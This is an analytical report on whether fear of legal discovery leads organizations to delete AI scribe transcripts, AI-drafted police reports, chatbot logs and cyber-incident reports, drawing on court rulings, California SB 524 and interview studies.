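The AMA and two Washington associations had argued that a scribe's recording is like dictation or handwritten notes, a temporary aid that "does not contain a practitioner's professional judgment". Their argument is doubtful for many visits. Some of the Toronto doctors said using a scribe had led them to explain more of their reasoning aloud, and Misrai and colleagues want to audit transcripts because they capture some of that reasoning. A recording also includes what the patient said, most of which a doctor's handwritten notes leave out.

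The ruling is about a patient's right to see records under one state's law. It did not settle whether a patient suing for malpractice could obtain such a recording through discovery, though the AMA thinks courts should protect the recordings from discovery as well. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

Still, the ruling gives clinics in Washington some reassurance that a patient can't get a recording just by asking for it. If clinics had been deleting recordings mainly to avoid such requests, some should now keep them longer. The word "solely" could limit how clinics use the recordings, though. Checking the scribe's accuracy would probably count as quality assurance, but a clinic that let doctors consult old recordings while treating patients would have a weaker claim to the exception.

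### Privacy as a reason to delete

Data minimization means keeping only the personal information a purpose requires, and only for as long as it requires. This principle gives hospitals a good reason to delete transcripts even if nobody ever sues. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 advises patients to refuse AI scribes partly because the software sends their conversations to another company, and it notes that transcripts are sensitive even when the audio is gone. Transcripts can also include other people's medical problems. One Toronto doctor's patient mentioned that his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe put this in the patient's note.

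Some patients might not agree to a recording without a promise to delete it. That promise wasn't enough for one man in the Toronto study, who had a very sensitive problem and wanted only his doctor to write about it. A hospital that kept every transcript for years might therefore get fewer recordings of the most sensitive visits.

Privacy and fear of lawsuits are both reasons to delete early, so a two-week schedule isn't enough to tell which motivated a hospital. The hospital's contract with its vendor might help. A hospital that cared mainly about privacy would try to stop the vendor from keeping its own copy, while one that cared mainly about malpractice suits would mind much less if the copy had no names, because a patient's lawyer would struggle to find the right visit in it. Vendors do keep such copies, so privacy is probably not the hospitals' only motive. But this is weak evidence,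 because removing names also partly protects privacy, and some hospitals may have had little power to change the contract.

Hospitals could also remove the names and keep the transcripts. Goodman and Morgan think this would eliminate many of the legal risks, and they suggest new legal protections for transcripts that researchers can still link to a patient. If hospitals knew about this option and still deleted everything, the reason might be cost, or that nobody in the hospital had asked for the transcripts.

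### Police reports without a first draft

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports. It works from the audio of an officer's body camera and leaves bracketed blanks for details it couldn't hear. The officer fills in the blanks, corrects the text, signs a statement that the report is accurate and pastes it into the department's records system. In the version that EFF investigated in 2025, the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports.)

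An Axon product manager said at a recorded roundtable that the company doesn't store the original draft "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and attorneys' offices. He added that customers didn't have to worry about extra copies.

This is unusually direct evidence of a motive, because the person explaining the missing record helped design the product. He might have meant that finding and handing over thousands of drafts would be a headache, or that defense lawyers would use differences between a draft and the final report to discredit an officer. Either way, his concern was disclosure, mainly in criminal cases. As Criminal Legal News explains, defendants have a right to review the evidence against them and how the authorities obtained it. He didn't mention that people can also sue the police for damages.

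EFF obtained records from dozens of police agencies that used Draft One. The audit logs showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required each report to include a disclosure that it could search for. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, Axon, which sells Draft One, said that it tracked the tool's use internally and exported the data for them.

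A hospital that deletes its recordings and transcripts has only the final note, while a police department that deletes AI drafts usually still has the body-camera footage and the final report, so a reviewer can often tell whether the report is accurate. But without the draft, the reviewer can't tell whether an error came from the officer or the AI, or whether officers correct the AI's mistakes. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say the AI wrote that part, and nobody could easily disprove it. Running the software on the footage again may not help, because it might produce a different draft.

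Axon's defense is that an officer who types a report in a word processor doesn't have to save every version. EFF replies that a typed report has one author throughout, while Axon's software writes the first version of a Draft One report. EFF has the better argument, because the sentences an officer deletes from an AI draft are some of the best evidence of how well the AI works, whereas deletions from a typed report reveal little about the word processor.

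Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) also justifies not saving an officer's work in the cloud as a way to keep copies of reports from building up outside the department's records system. That is sensible record management, but the department could have stored the draft in its own system too.

Privacy is also a much weaker explanation for deletion here than in hospitals, because the department already keeps the footage the draft comes from, and that footage reveals far more about the people in it than the draft does. Storage cost explains even less. If each of Palm Beach County's 3,000 drafts had 500 words, together they would take up about nine megabytes, roughly as much as a few photographs.

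### What California now requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, KVPR (2025) reported, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's summary. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has rules for any official police report that AI wrote in full or in part:

- The report must name the AI program and state that AI helped write it.
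- The officer must sign it and verify that the facts are correct.
- The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

The law also says the draft is not the officer's statement. This should make it harder for a defense lawyer to treat the AI's mistakes as things the officer once said, which removes part of the reason for not keeping the draft.

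Before the law passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it at the time, because the program didn't keep drafts. The public defenders who sponsored the bill told legislators that departments would only have to adjust the program's settings, and they were right that the change would be easy. Axon had designed the program not to keep drafts, but it reversed that decision soon after a law required drafts to be kept. It announced a feature for December 2025 that lets American agencies keep the original drafts, and its guide says the feature supports the new legislation.

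The new feature is off by default because, Axon says, agencies should update their policies before they start storing drafts. The feature saves the AI's unedited draft but not the officer's later edits, although a reviewer can compare the draft with the final report. An agency can choose to delete each draft along with the footage it came from. In California, this would break the law if the agency kept the report longer than the footage, and Axon advises agencies in that position to keep their drafts indefinitely.

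There is a more serious gap. Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can type or dictate additional details for the AI to work into the draft, and Axon records that the officer added something but not what it was. If the saved draft says that a suspect reached for his waistband and nothing on the footage confirms it, a reviewer can't tell whether the officer supplied that detail or the AI invented it. The public defenders' director said in a press release from Senator Arreguín's office that "everyone in the legal system" deserves "to know who wrote the police report". A department can follow SB 524 and still be unable to tell whether the officer or the AI was the source of the most important sentence in a report.

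### Would clearer law have saved the records?

Byrne was sure that courts would allow discovery of a recording, and Axon's product manager assumed that someone would have to disclose a stored draft. Neither complained that the law was unclear. A court ruling either way would have removed any remaining doubt, but a ruling that they were right would have made deletion more attractive, while a ruling that they were wrong would have made the records safer to keep. The effect of clearer law therefore depends on whether it requires disclosure, which suggests that discoverability matters more than uncertainty in both cases.

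Uncertainty could still contribute to the hospitals' decisions. Misrai and colleagues note that whether transcripts are discoverable varies by jurisdiction, and *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, explains that malpractice standards differ by state. Nobody knows how jurors will react to small differences between a transcript and an AI-written note. A cautious lawyer might assume the worst and delete transcripts that would, on average, have helped the hospital. But Goodman and Morgan's account, at least in summary, is about a paper trail that patients' lawyers could use, and doesn't mention this uncertainty.

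The clearest complaint about uncertainty came from the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers and opposed SB 524, a record-keeping law. It told legislators that officers might break the law without realizing it, because the bill's definition of AI could include spell-checkers. It also feared that superiors could mistake an innocent failure to save a draft for deliberate noncompliance and discipline the officer. The enacted definition covers systems that write narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report, so an ordinary spell-checker seems to fall outside it. An officer who was still unsure could avoid the problem by writing reports without AI.

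However, the association's first objection was that defense lawyers would use the disclosure to attack officers' reports. This objection would apply equally if every officer understood the law perfectly.

Utah could be usefully compared with California. Its law requires a disclaimer on AI-written police reports and a certification that the officer checked them, but EFF's account mentions no duty to keep the draft. Police in Utah can presumably switch on the same Axon feature as police in California. If hardly any do, that would suggest that departments don't want to keep drafts unless a law requires it.

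Police agencies' reluctance to keep AI drafts wouldn't prove that they fear disclosure. Axon's Draft One can insert absurd sentences into a draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, to make sure that officers read it before submitting it. These sentences aren't part of the saved draft and would give a defense lawyer very little to use, yet Axon's chief executive said that most agencies didn't want that feature either.

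## Have court rulings on AI chats led organizations to keep fewer of them?

Since 2025, American trial courts have decided several disputes over who may see chatbot conversations, while police drafts and scribe transcripts have rarely come before a judge. Law firms have used the decisions to advise companies on what to keep. If fear of discovery leads organizations to delete records, we would expect companies to have started deleting more of their chats.

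### OpenAI's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023 over its use of Times articles, and other news organizations brought similar suits. They wanted to search ChatGPT's past answers for passages from their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some conversations, including ones users had asked it to delete. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymize the deleted chats instead. By May, OpenAI hadn't said it would. Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a privacy law required OpenAI to delete them.

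OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order would make it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organizations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he said it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If they do, the surviving chats would make infringement look rarer than it is.

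OpenAI's duty to save new chats lasted about four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end it as of September 26, 2025, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025). OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside and keep saving chats from a short list of accounts.

Meanwhile, the news organizations were asking for logs. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymized conversations but then wanted to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample and that Stein affirmed her order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had compared its users to people on a wiretapped phone call. Stein thought the users' privacy interest was weaker than that of people who are wiretapped,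 because they had given ChatGPT their words voluntarily and OpenAI kept the conversations "in the normal course of business", according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?* In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

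Judges don't grant every request of this kind. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes how Wang refused to make the Times produce logs of its own staff's AI use. She estimated that the Times would have had to spend over 1,300 hours and more than $1 million reviewing more than 80,000 entries. She found that the logs weren't relevant to the central issue, and that the cost would have been disproportionate even if they were.

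The preservation order made OpenAI keep more records. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should keep fewer, because Stein's reasoning suggests that chats a company routinely stores are easier for an opponent in a lawsuit to get.

### Failed tests and the denominator

Music publishers sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, over song lyrics. To gather evidence, they had prompted Claude to see whether it would reproduce the lyrics. In May 2025 the court let them withhold prompts their complaint didn't rely on, because a lawyer's undisclosed prompts can be protected work product. The publishers had already handed over 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs.

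That protection shrank once the publishers planned to have their investigators testify. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), the witnesses would say they could still get lyrics out of Claude, despite its new guardrails, with prompts that "anyone could do". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled in December 2025 that Anthropic needed the unsuccessful prompts to cross-examine the witnesses. She ordered the publishers to produce everything their investigators and client witnesses had tried since the suit began. She required only statistics for the tests they ran before the suit, which the publishers planned to use for a narrower point.

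She reasoned that a party "supplying the numerator" has to let the other side discover the denominator, which here is the number of prompts the investigators tried. Fifty infringing answers would be most of the results from 60 prompts but only 1% of the results from 5,000.

Prompts that lawyers wrote and kept to themselves stayed protected, but *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) points out that prompts lawyers wrote for the investigators to use did not. An organization that hopes to cite its own AI tests in court therefore has a good reason to log the failures, as an auditor would also want. An organization that expects its tests to go badly might instead leave them to its lawyers and never mention them.

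### Opposite answers on the same day

On February 10, 2026, two federal judges ruled on whether people preparing for a legal case could keep their chatbot conversations private. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled against Bradley Heppner, a former executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. He included information from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home.

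A week later, in his written opinion in *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer. The chats also weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Nor had Heppner's lawyers told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have been acting as their agent. Work-product protection also failed because, in Rakoff's view, it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own.

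Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing the company Gilbarco in Michigan for employment discrimination. Gilbarco requested all documents about her use of AI in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026), a magistrate judge, denied the request, partly because it was late and the material was barely relevant. He also held that the civil rule protects what a party prepares for litigation, whether or not the party has a lawyer. He found that Warner hadn't waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because a party waives it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and chatbots "are tools, not persons". He added that Gilbarco needed to be less preoccupied with Warner's use of AI.

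The judges disagree about whether work-product protection covers a client's own preparation, a more basic difference than Warner acting as her own lawyer or one case being criminal and the other civil. Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier civil decision from his own district that had protected such preparation. In March, the federal court in Colorado that heard *Morgan v. V2X* came closer to Patti's view and found nothing in the civil rule that makes protection depend on a lawyer's involvement, as Boxer and colleagues explain. A Texas court also protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

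A manager who asks a chatbot about a looming lawsuit can't be sure whether the other side will read the conversation. This legal uncertainty is about discovery, not about who would be liable for a harm, and it affects only a small share of chats. Neither Rakoff's reasoning nor Patti's would protect a conversation about next quarter's sales forecast, because nobody wrote it to prepare for litigation or to get legal advice.

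### A sieve with no complete record

An expert witness is even less able to keep prompts private. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, worked with a computational scientist who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter a large set of documents. She testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose her team's prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first federal decision of its kind.

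Judge Vernon Oliver affirmed the order in November. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he held that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of "the basis" for her opinions. The group has until December 18 to comply, but it told Shell in 2025 that nobody had saved the experimental prompts. Shell can read the documents Oreskes relied on, but without a complete set of prompts, it will have trouble checking whether the screening excluded documents that contradict her opinions.

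This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. The two sides had agreed in August 2024 on which expert materials to exchange, and their agreement didn't mention AI. The filtering took place between March and July 2025, well before any judge had ruled on an expert's prompts.

### What law firms advised

Much of the advice that followed would leave companies with better records. Cox and Dabdoub recommend buying enterprise licenses for the leading AI models, using a controlled set of tools for legal work, and assuming that everything else is an ordinary business record. They also want legal holds to cover prompts, outputs and logs. Susskind wants lawyers to find out which employees use AI, which tools they use, and where the data ends up. Maatman and colleagues go further and tell companies to build "pause" controls, so they can stop automatic deletion for one region or product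 without stopping it everywhere.

Other advice would leave auditors fewer chats to check. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026), by three lawyers from the firm Milbank, suggests that companies could discard chats after 21 days unless the employee is under a litigation hold. It mainly discusses chatbots that answer legal questions, but a company could easily apply the same setting to all its chatbots. An auditor who visited every three months would then find chats from only the last three weeks, or about 23% of the period. CDF Labor Law's *Are AI Chats Privileged?* (2026) tells employers to "consider document retention practices", without saying whether to keep chats for more or less time.

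| Advice | Given by | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Move staff to approved enterprise tools | Cox and Dabdoub; Boxer and colleagues | Easier, if staff don't turn to personal accounts |
| Extend legal holds to prompts and logs | Cox and Dabdoub; Susskind; Maatman and colleagues | Easier, but only once a dispute is in sight |
| Keep failed tests if the results may become evidence | Cox and Dabdoub | Easier |
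| Label documents made with AI | Boxer and colleagues | Easier |
| Discard chats after 21 days | Bloomberg Law | Harder |
| Have lawyers direct AI use on legal matters | Bloomberg Law; Boxer and colleagues | Easier for the company's lawyers, harder for outsiders |
| Caution staff against AI note-takers | Boies Schiller Flexner | Less AI use to oversee, and fewer records of meetings |
| Have the provider store nothing | Bloomberg Law | Harder for the provider; otherwise depends on the customer's own copy |

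Sending AI work through lawyers is the hardest of these to classify. The Milbank lawyers suggest setting up a company's legal chatbot as an agent of its lawyers and sending them summaries of employees' questions. Qualified lawyers would then read about the problems employees raise, which is more supervision than most chatbots get. But if a court accepts the arrangement, a regulator or an injured customer may never see the chats. Companies have long used lawyers in a similar way to keep reports on data breaches private.

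Claiming privilege can also require extra records. Williams Mullen's *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) advises companies to record when and why they shared particular prompts and outputs with a lawyer, because putting the chats in the lawyer's files probably isn't enough to make them privileged. A company that follows this advice documents its AI use more carefully, but does so to keep others from reading those records.

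*Heppner* also gives some executives a reason to avoid their company's AI system. An executive who is under investigation and has a personal lawyer has good reason not to prepare with the company's chatbot, because the company controls the data and could give it to prosecutors. An executive who used a consumer chatbot instead would have the same problem Heppner had. The Milbank lawyers suggest that the executive's own lawyer provide a separate tool. This is sensible legal advice, but it means the company can no longer see that AI use.

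### AI meeting recorders

AI note-takers join a meeting, transcribe it and write a summary. Boies Schiller Flexner argues that Rakoff's conclusion about Claude would apply to these tools, and that companies should therefore caution employees against using them.

The comparison is weaker than the firm suggests, because Heppner was talking to Claude, whereas people in a meeting are talking to each other. If a lawyer is advising them, Rakoff's point that an AI system isn't a lawyer doesn't determine whether the conversation is privileged. His point about confidentiality could still matter if the note-taker's vendor may train on the recording or share it. If no lawyer is present, the conversation usually wasn't privileged anyway, and the note-taker only gives the other side a transcript where it would otherwise have had to rely on people's memories.

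A ban on AI note-takers removes more evidence about what people said than about the AI. Oversight of the AI suffers more if the company allows the tool but keeps only the summary, because nobody can then check the summary against the transcript, as with a hospital's AI scribe.

Some note-takers run in the background, as Susskind mentions, so a company may have transcripts that its lawyers don't know about. The problem is worse if an employee installs a note-taker after the company has banned them, because the company can't manage those transcripts and an opponent in a lawsuit may eventually find them.

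### What zero data retention gives up

Under zero data retention, an AI provider stores no prompts or outputs after answering. The Milbank lawyers treat it as a basic requirement for legal work, along with a ban on training, a promise of confidentiality, and notice of any legal demand for the data. Zero data retention protects customers because the provider can't hand over chats it doesn't have.

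The OpenAI litigation makes a provider that never stores chats more attractive than one that promises to delete them after, say, a month. Users who deleted their conversations in the summer of 2025 had good reason to expect they would soon be erased, but Wang's order required OpenAI to keep them. If the provider never stores the chats, such an order would preserve much less.

But the customer may still have copies. Zero retention at Anthropic would not have kept Heppner's reports from the FBI, because they were in his house. It might have helped him argue that the chats were confidential, but he would still have lost on the other grounds. A bank's auditors would lose very little if its provider stored nothing and the bank kept every chat itself for seven years. If the bank deleted its own copies after 21 days, nobody could check a month-old chat.

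The provider also loses the ability to search past chats for misuse. Suppose a criminal wants help with malware and splits the job into 30 requests over a week, each of which looks like ordinary programming. A filter that checks each request as it arrives may let all 30 through, while an investigator with stored logs could connect them. Under zero data retention, the filter still runs, but the investigator has no stored logs from the provider to search. The customer might keep its own logs, but those are little help if the customer is the criminal.

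A provider also needs old conversations to investigate its own mistakes. If a model update in April caused wrong answers about drug doses and a hospital noticed in June, the provider could look for the same error at other hospitals only if someone had kept the chats. Keeping chats for a short period, with strict limits on who can read them, would still allow some of these investigations, but the provider can't promise that a court will respect those limits.

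Outside these special contracts, the terms in force in March 2026 gave providers considerable freedom with consumers' chats. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI reserved the right to disclose them to authorities, "industry peers, or other third parties" at its discretion, and Anthropic could disclose them in any way the law allowed. Google limited disclosure to legal demands, but it trained on consumer chats and warned users that reviewers might see them. Consumer policies could also cover products whose names sound like business plans, such as Claude Team, ChatGPT Pro and the starter edition of Gemini Enterprise.

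Providers often update these terms, and a company may have to prove on short notice which ones applied. In *Heppner*, the government quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documents showing that it governed Heppner's account. Even a company that keeps nothing else would benefit from keeping a dated copy of its contract.

Courts can also push companies toward tools that store less. The *Morgan* court restricted where the parties could put each other's confidential documents. Smith (2026) explains in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* that a contract must bar the AI provider from training on such documents, and that the user must have a right to have them deleted. The plaintiff also had to name any AI platform he used with them. The ruling therefore made the choice of tool more visible but left the provider with less to keep. Its purpose was to protect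 confidentiality, not to avoid liability.

### Advice is not evidence of deletion

None of these law firms reports how many clients have followed its advice. Some lawyers recommend shorter retention and zero storage by providers, but their articles don't show that companies have changed their settings, banned note-takers or kept fewer chats. Lawyers also publish such articles partly to attract clients, and a client who reads about 21-day deletion may not adopt it.

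The court records describe missing chats, but the timing is wrong for the rulings to have caused the losses. Oreskes's team did its filtering before *Heppner* and *Warner*, and before the order about its own prompts. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them. They say the deletions began before Wang's preservation order and continued after it. OpenAI had told Wang that users' requests and privacy laws required deletions. Even if the allegation is true, it concerns evidence in a lawsuit already under way and doesn't show that a company shortened its retention schedule in response to someone else's case.

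Retention settings would be much better evidence. Companies that buy enterprise chatbots could look up when an administrator last changed how long chats are kept. If many had shortened that period in the months after February 2026, *Heppner* would be a plausible cause, especially if they did so only for tools that handle legal questions. If they shortened it for every chatbot at once, storage costs or a new privacy policy could also explain the change.

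An appellate decision could help show whether companies delete AI chats because the law is unclear or because they fear discovery, but only if it adopted Rakoff's view for civil cases. Companies that then kept chats longer would probably have been deleting them because of the uncertainty, while those that kept fewer would probably be worried about opponents reading them. A decision adopting Patti's view would give both groups a reason to keep more.

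## What happened in other fields when internal records could be used in court?

Courts have been ruling on AI chats for less than two years, so it is hard to tell whether organizations have changed their habits in response. Companies that suffer cyberattacks have been dealing with a similar problem for longer. They usually hire a cybersecurity firm to find out how the hackers got in, and someone has to decide whether the investigators should write down what they learn. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) asked the people involved how they decide. Their study is probably the most detailed evidence from any field on how fear of legal discovery affects records.

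The researchers conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper that draws on the same interviews, lists 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. The findings on written reports come mainly from 23 of the lawyers, who specialize in responding to breaches.

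### The Capital One report

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report had a timeline of the attack, an analysis of which defenses had failed and a list of things to fix. Mandiant sent it to Debevoise, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some of its technical staff. This was standard practice, meant to make the report privileged or at least protected work product.

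Customers sued Capital One, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report on the breach. Capital One had failed to show that Mandiant would have written an essentially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had Mandiant on retainer for nearly identical services before the breach, and at first paid it from a "business critical" budget rather than its legal budget.

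Many lawyers responded by asking for fewer reports. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of investigations produced a written report before the ruling and fewer than 25% did afterward. Another had received none since. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to cover "all the screw ups".

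Law firms gave similar advice in public. In January 2021, another federal court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to give a report on its data breach to a client who was suing it. *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* (Milch, 2021) says that the law firm Debevoise then suggested on its blog that companies consider having no report at all. Another law firm, Hinshaw, also tells companies to think about whether they want a written report in its alert *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?*

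Lawyers who do allow a report usually help to write it. One lawyer gives investigators guidelines such as "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Recommendations worry the lawyers most, because if a report lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, the victims of the next breach can ask why it ignored the other six.

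The reports that do get written are also unrepresentative. Several lawyers said they were more willing to have a report when the company had been well defended, and least willing when its security had been terrible. Suppose that 40 of 100 hacked companies had good security and 60 had bad security, and that lawyers allow a report in half of the good cases and 5% of the bad ones. That would produce 20 reports about good security and three about bad security. Someone who read all 23 would conclude that 87% of hacked companies had been well defended, when the true figure is 40%.

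### What the missing reports cost

The breached company itself may learn less without a written report. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they couldn't read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needed to block them, and that the employee who heard their advice might soon leave. The company's IT department also finds it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements. Many lawyers, however, thought a spoken briefing or a lawyer's memo was good enough. Some pointed out that investigators' recommendations were often boilerplate, or advertisements for the investigators' other services.

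Insurers pay for a large share of these investigations and could use the results from many companies to work out which defenses prevent attacks. But one of the largest American cyber insurers sees a report in fewer than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. Insurers mostly get phone calls from lawyers instead. A broker said lawyers sometimes showed slides but didn't allow screenshots. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt the company's method for judging ransomware risk from personal understanding, "not from real data".

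Regulators varied in how much they could find out. One regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because usually nobody had written one, though a phone call was often enough to establish whether the company had broken the law. A state insurance regulator learned more from insurers that had been hacked, because it could threaten to revoke their licenses. One lawyer always cooperated with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) because clients needed its goodwill for other business, but many thought it wasn't worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission.

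Breaches of credit card data are an exception. The card industry's rules require a certified firm to investigate and share its findings with the industry. A company that wants to keep accepting cards therefore can't avoid creating a record, even if its lawyers would prefer not to.

### Unclear law or clear exposure?

Schwarcz and colleagues attribute much of this to legal uncertainty, and the law on these reports is hard to predict. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (2022), an earlier article by the same researchers, describes a 2021 ruling that let the hotel chain Marriott keep a report by IBM private. IBM had worked for Marriott since 2011, much as Mandiant had already worked for Capital One. Marriott had signed a new agreement with IBM and its own lawyers after the breach, but Capital One had signed a new agreement too.

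Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the decision to write nothing, though. One lawyer, who sounded sure of the law, said that courts "no longer respect privilege on the report, therefore we're not creating the report." A ruling that these reports are never privileged would make the law clear and presumably lead to even fewer of them.

The Capital One ruling also made disclosure seem more likely, which would matter even to a company that doesn't mind uncertainty. Suppose a report would add $1,000,000 to the cost of a lawsuit if the customers obtained it. If the ruling raised the chance of that from 20% to 60%, the report's expected cost rose from $200,000 to $600,000. A company that valued the report at $400,000 would have wanted one before the ruling but not after.

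Uncertainty is a better explanation for what lawyers do with reports that already exist. A number of them thought that a company could probably share a report with its insurer without losing privilege, but they still refused to share it because no court had decided the question. A clear ruling in favor of sharing would remove that reason. (Some lawyers had another one, which was that the insurer might use the report to deny the claim or raise premiums.)

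Uncertainty also helps explain some odd choices about how to run an investigation. Some lawyers hire investigators who have never seen the company's network, and send IT employees out of a call as soon as they have answered a question. These steps can slow the response while the hackers may still be inside the network, but they make the investigation look more like legal work. They would be pointless if the report were certain to be privileged or certain not to be. But in both cases, the lawyers are uncertain about privilege, not about whether the company is liable for the breach.

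### Security reports written before a breach

The study offers a useful comparison, because privilege law is much clearer for documents written before a breach than for those written after one. Companies routinely pay for security assessments and penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in. Courts rarely treat the results as privileged, because the work is ordinary business and there is no lawsuit to prepare for. The health insurer Premera, for example, could not keep its 2013 and 2014 audits privileged after it was hacked. If lawyers restricted writing only when they were unsure about privilege, they would not restrict it in these assessments.

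Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that part of their job was to prevent assessments that made a client look bad. One had recently seen a terrible result and told the testers to leave it as a draft. Another removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" before the client saw the report, and a third said that especially negative reports never reached the client. Clear legal exposure, even without uncertainty, is therefore enough to make some lawyers suppress or soften a record.

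Before a breach, the effect seems much smaller than it is afterward. Woods and colleagues describe most of the changes to assessments as superficial, and most interviewees thought companies would keep testing their security regardless. The chance of a lawsuit also differs greatly before and after a breach, so uncertainty may not explain the difference in effect. Suppose a damaging document would again add $1,000,000 to the cost of a lawsuit and would be certain to come out in one. If the chance of a relevant lawsuit is 0.5% before a breach and 20% afterward, the document's expected cost is $5,000 before and $200,000 after. A company might happily accept the $5,000 cost to learn where its defenses are weak.

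One lawyer made roughly this argument, saying that a company was very unlikely to be attacked through the same flaw that an assessment had found. The law that applies before a breach isn't perfectly clear to everyone either. Another lawyer warns clients that privilege probably won't cover their tests, and definitely won't unless they go through a lawyer. So the comparison shows that lawyers will restrict records even when there is little legal uncertainty, but it can't show how much more they restrict them because of uncertainty.

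### How far to trust the interviews

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't provide definitive evidence of how common a practice is or what causes it. "About half" refers to a sample of only 23 lawyers, who weren't chosen at random. The lawyer who went from 75% with reports to 75% without them was estimating from memory. Woods and colleagues add that people have an interest in not blaming their own profession, so they present what interviewees said about the harm to security as opinions. They suggest a better study for future work, which would measure how long companies take to contain an attack under different legal strategies.

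Lawyers may also have a commercial reason to emphasize privilege. Few of them are technical experts, and privilege is the main reason they run these investigations. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and the law firms most determined to keep investigations confidential tend to handle smaller attacks, which are less likely to lead to expensive lawsuits. Schwarcz and colleagues think these firms could plausibly be emphasizing confidentiality to protect their market position. If so, some of the paperwork is missing because lawyers are in charge, and a clearer rule on privilege might change less than expected.

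Woods told the technology news site The Stack that the more extreme practices are much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over data breaches matter less. We would expect this if American lawyers are responding to the threat of litigation. Woods's claim is an impression rather than a measurement, but researchers could test it by comparing how often the same cybersecurity firm writes a report for its British and American clients.

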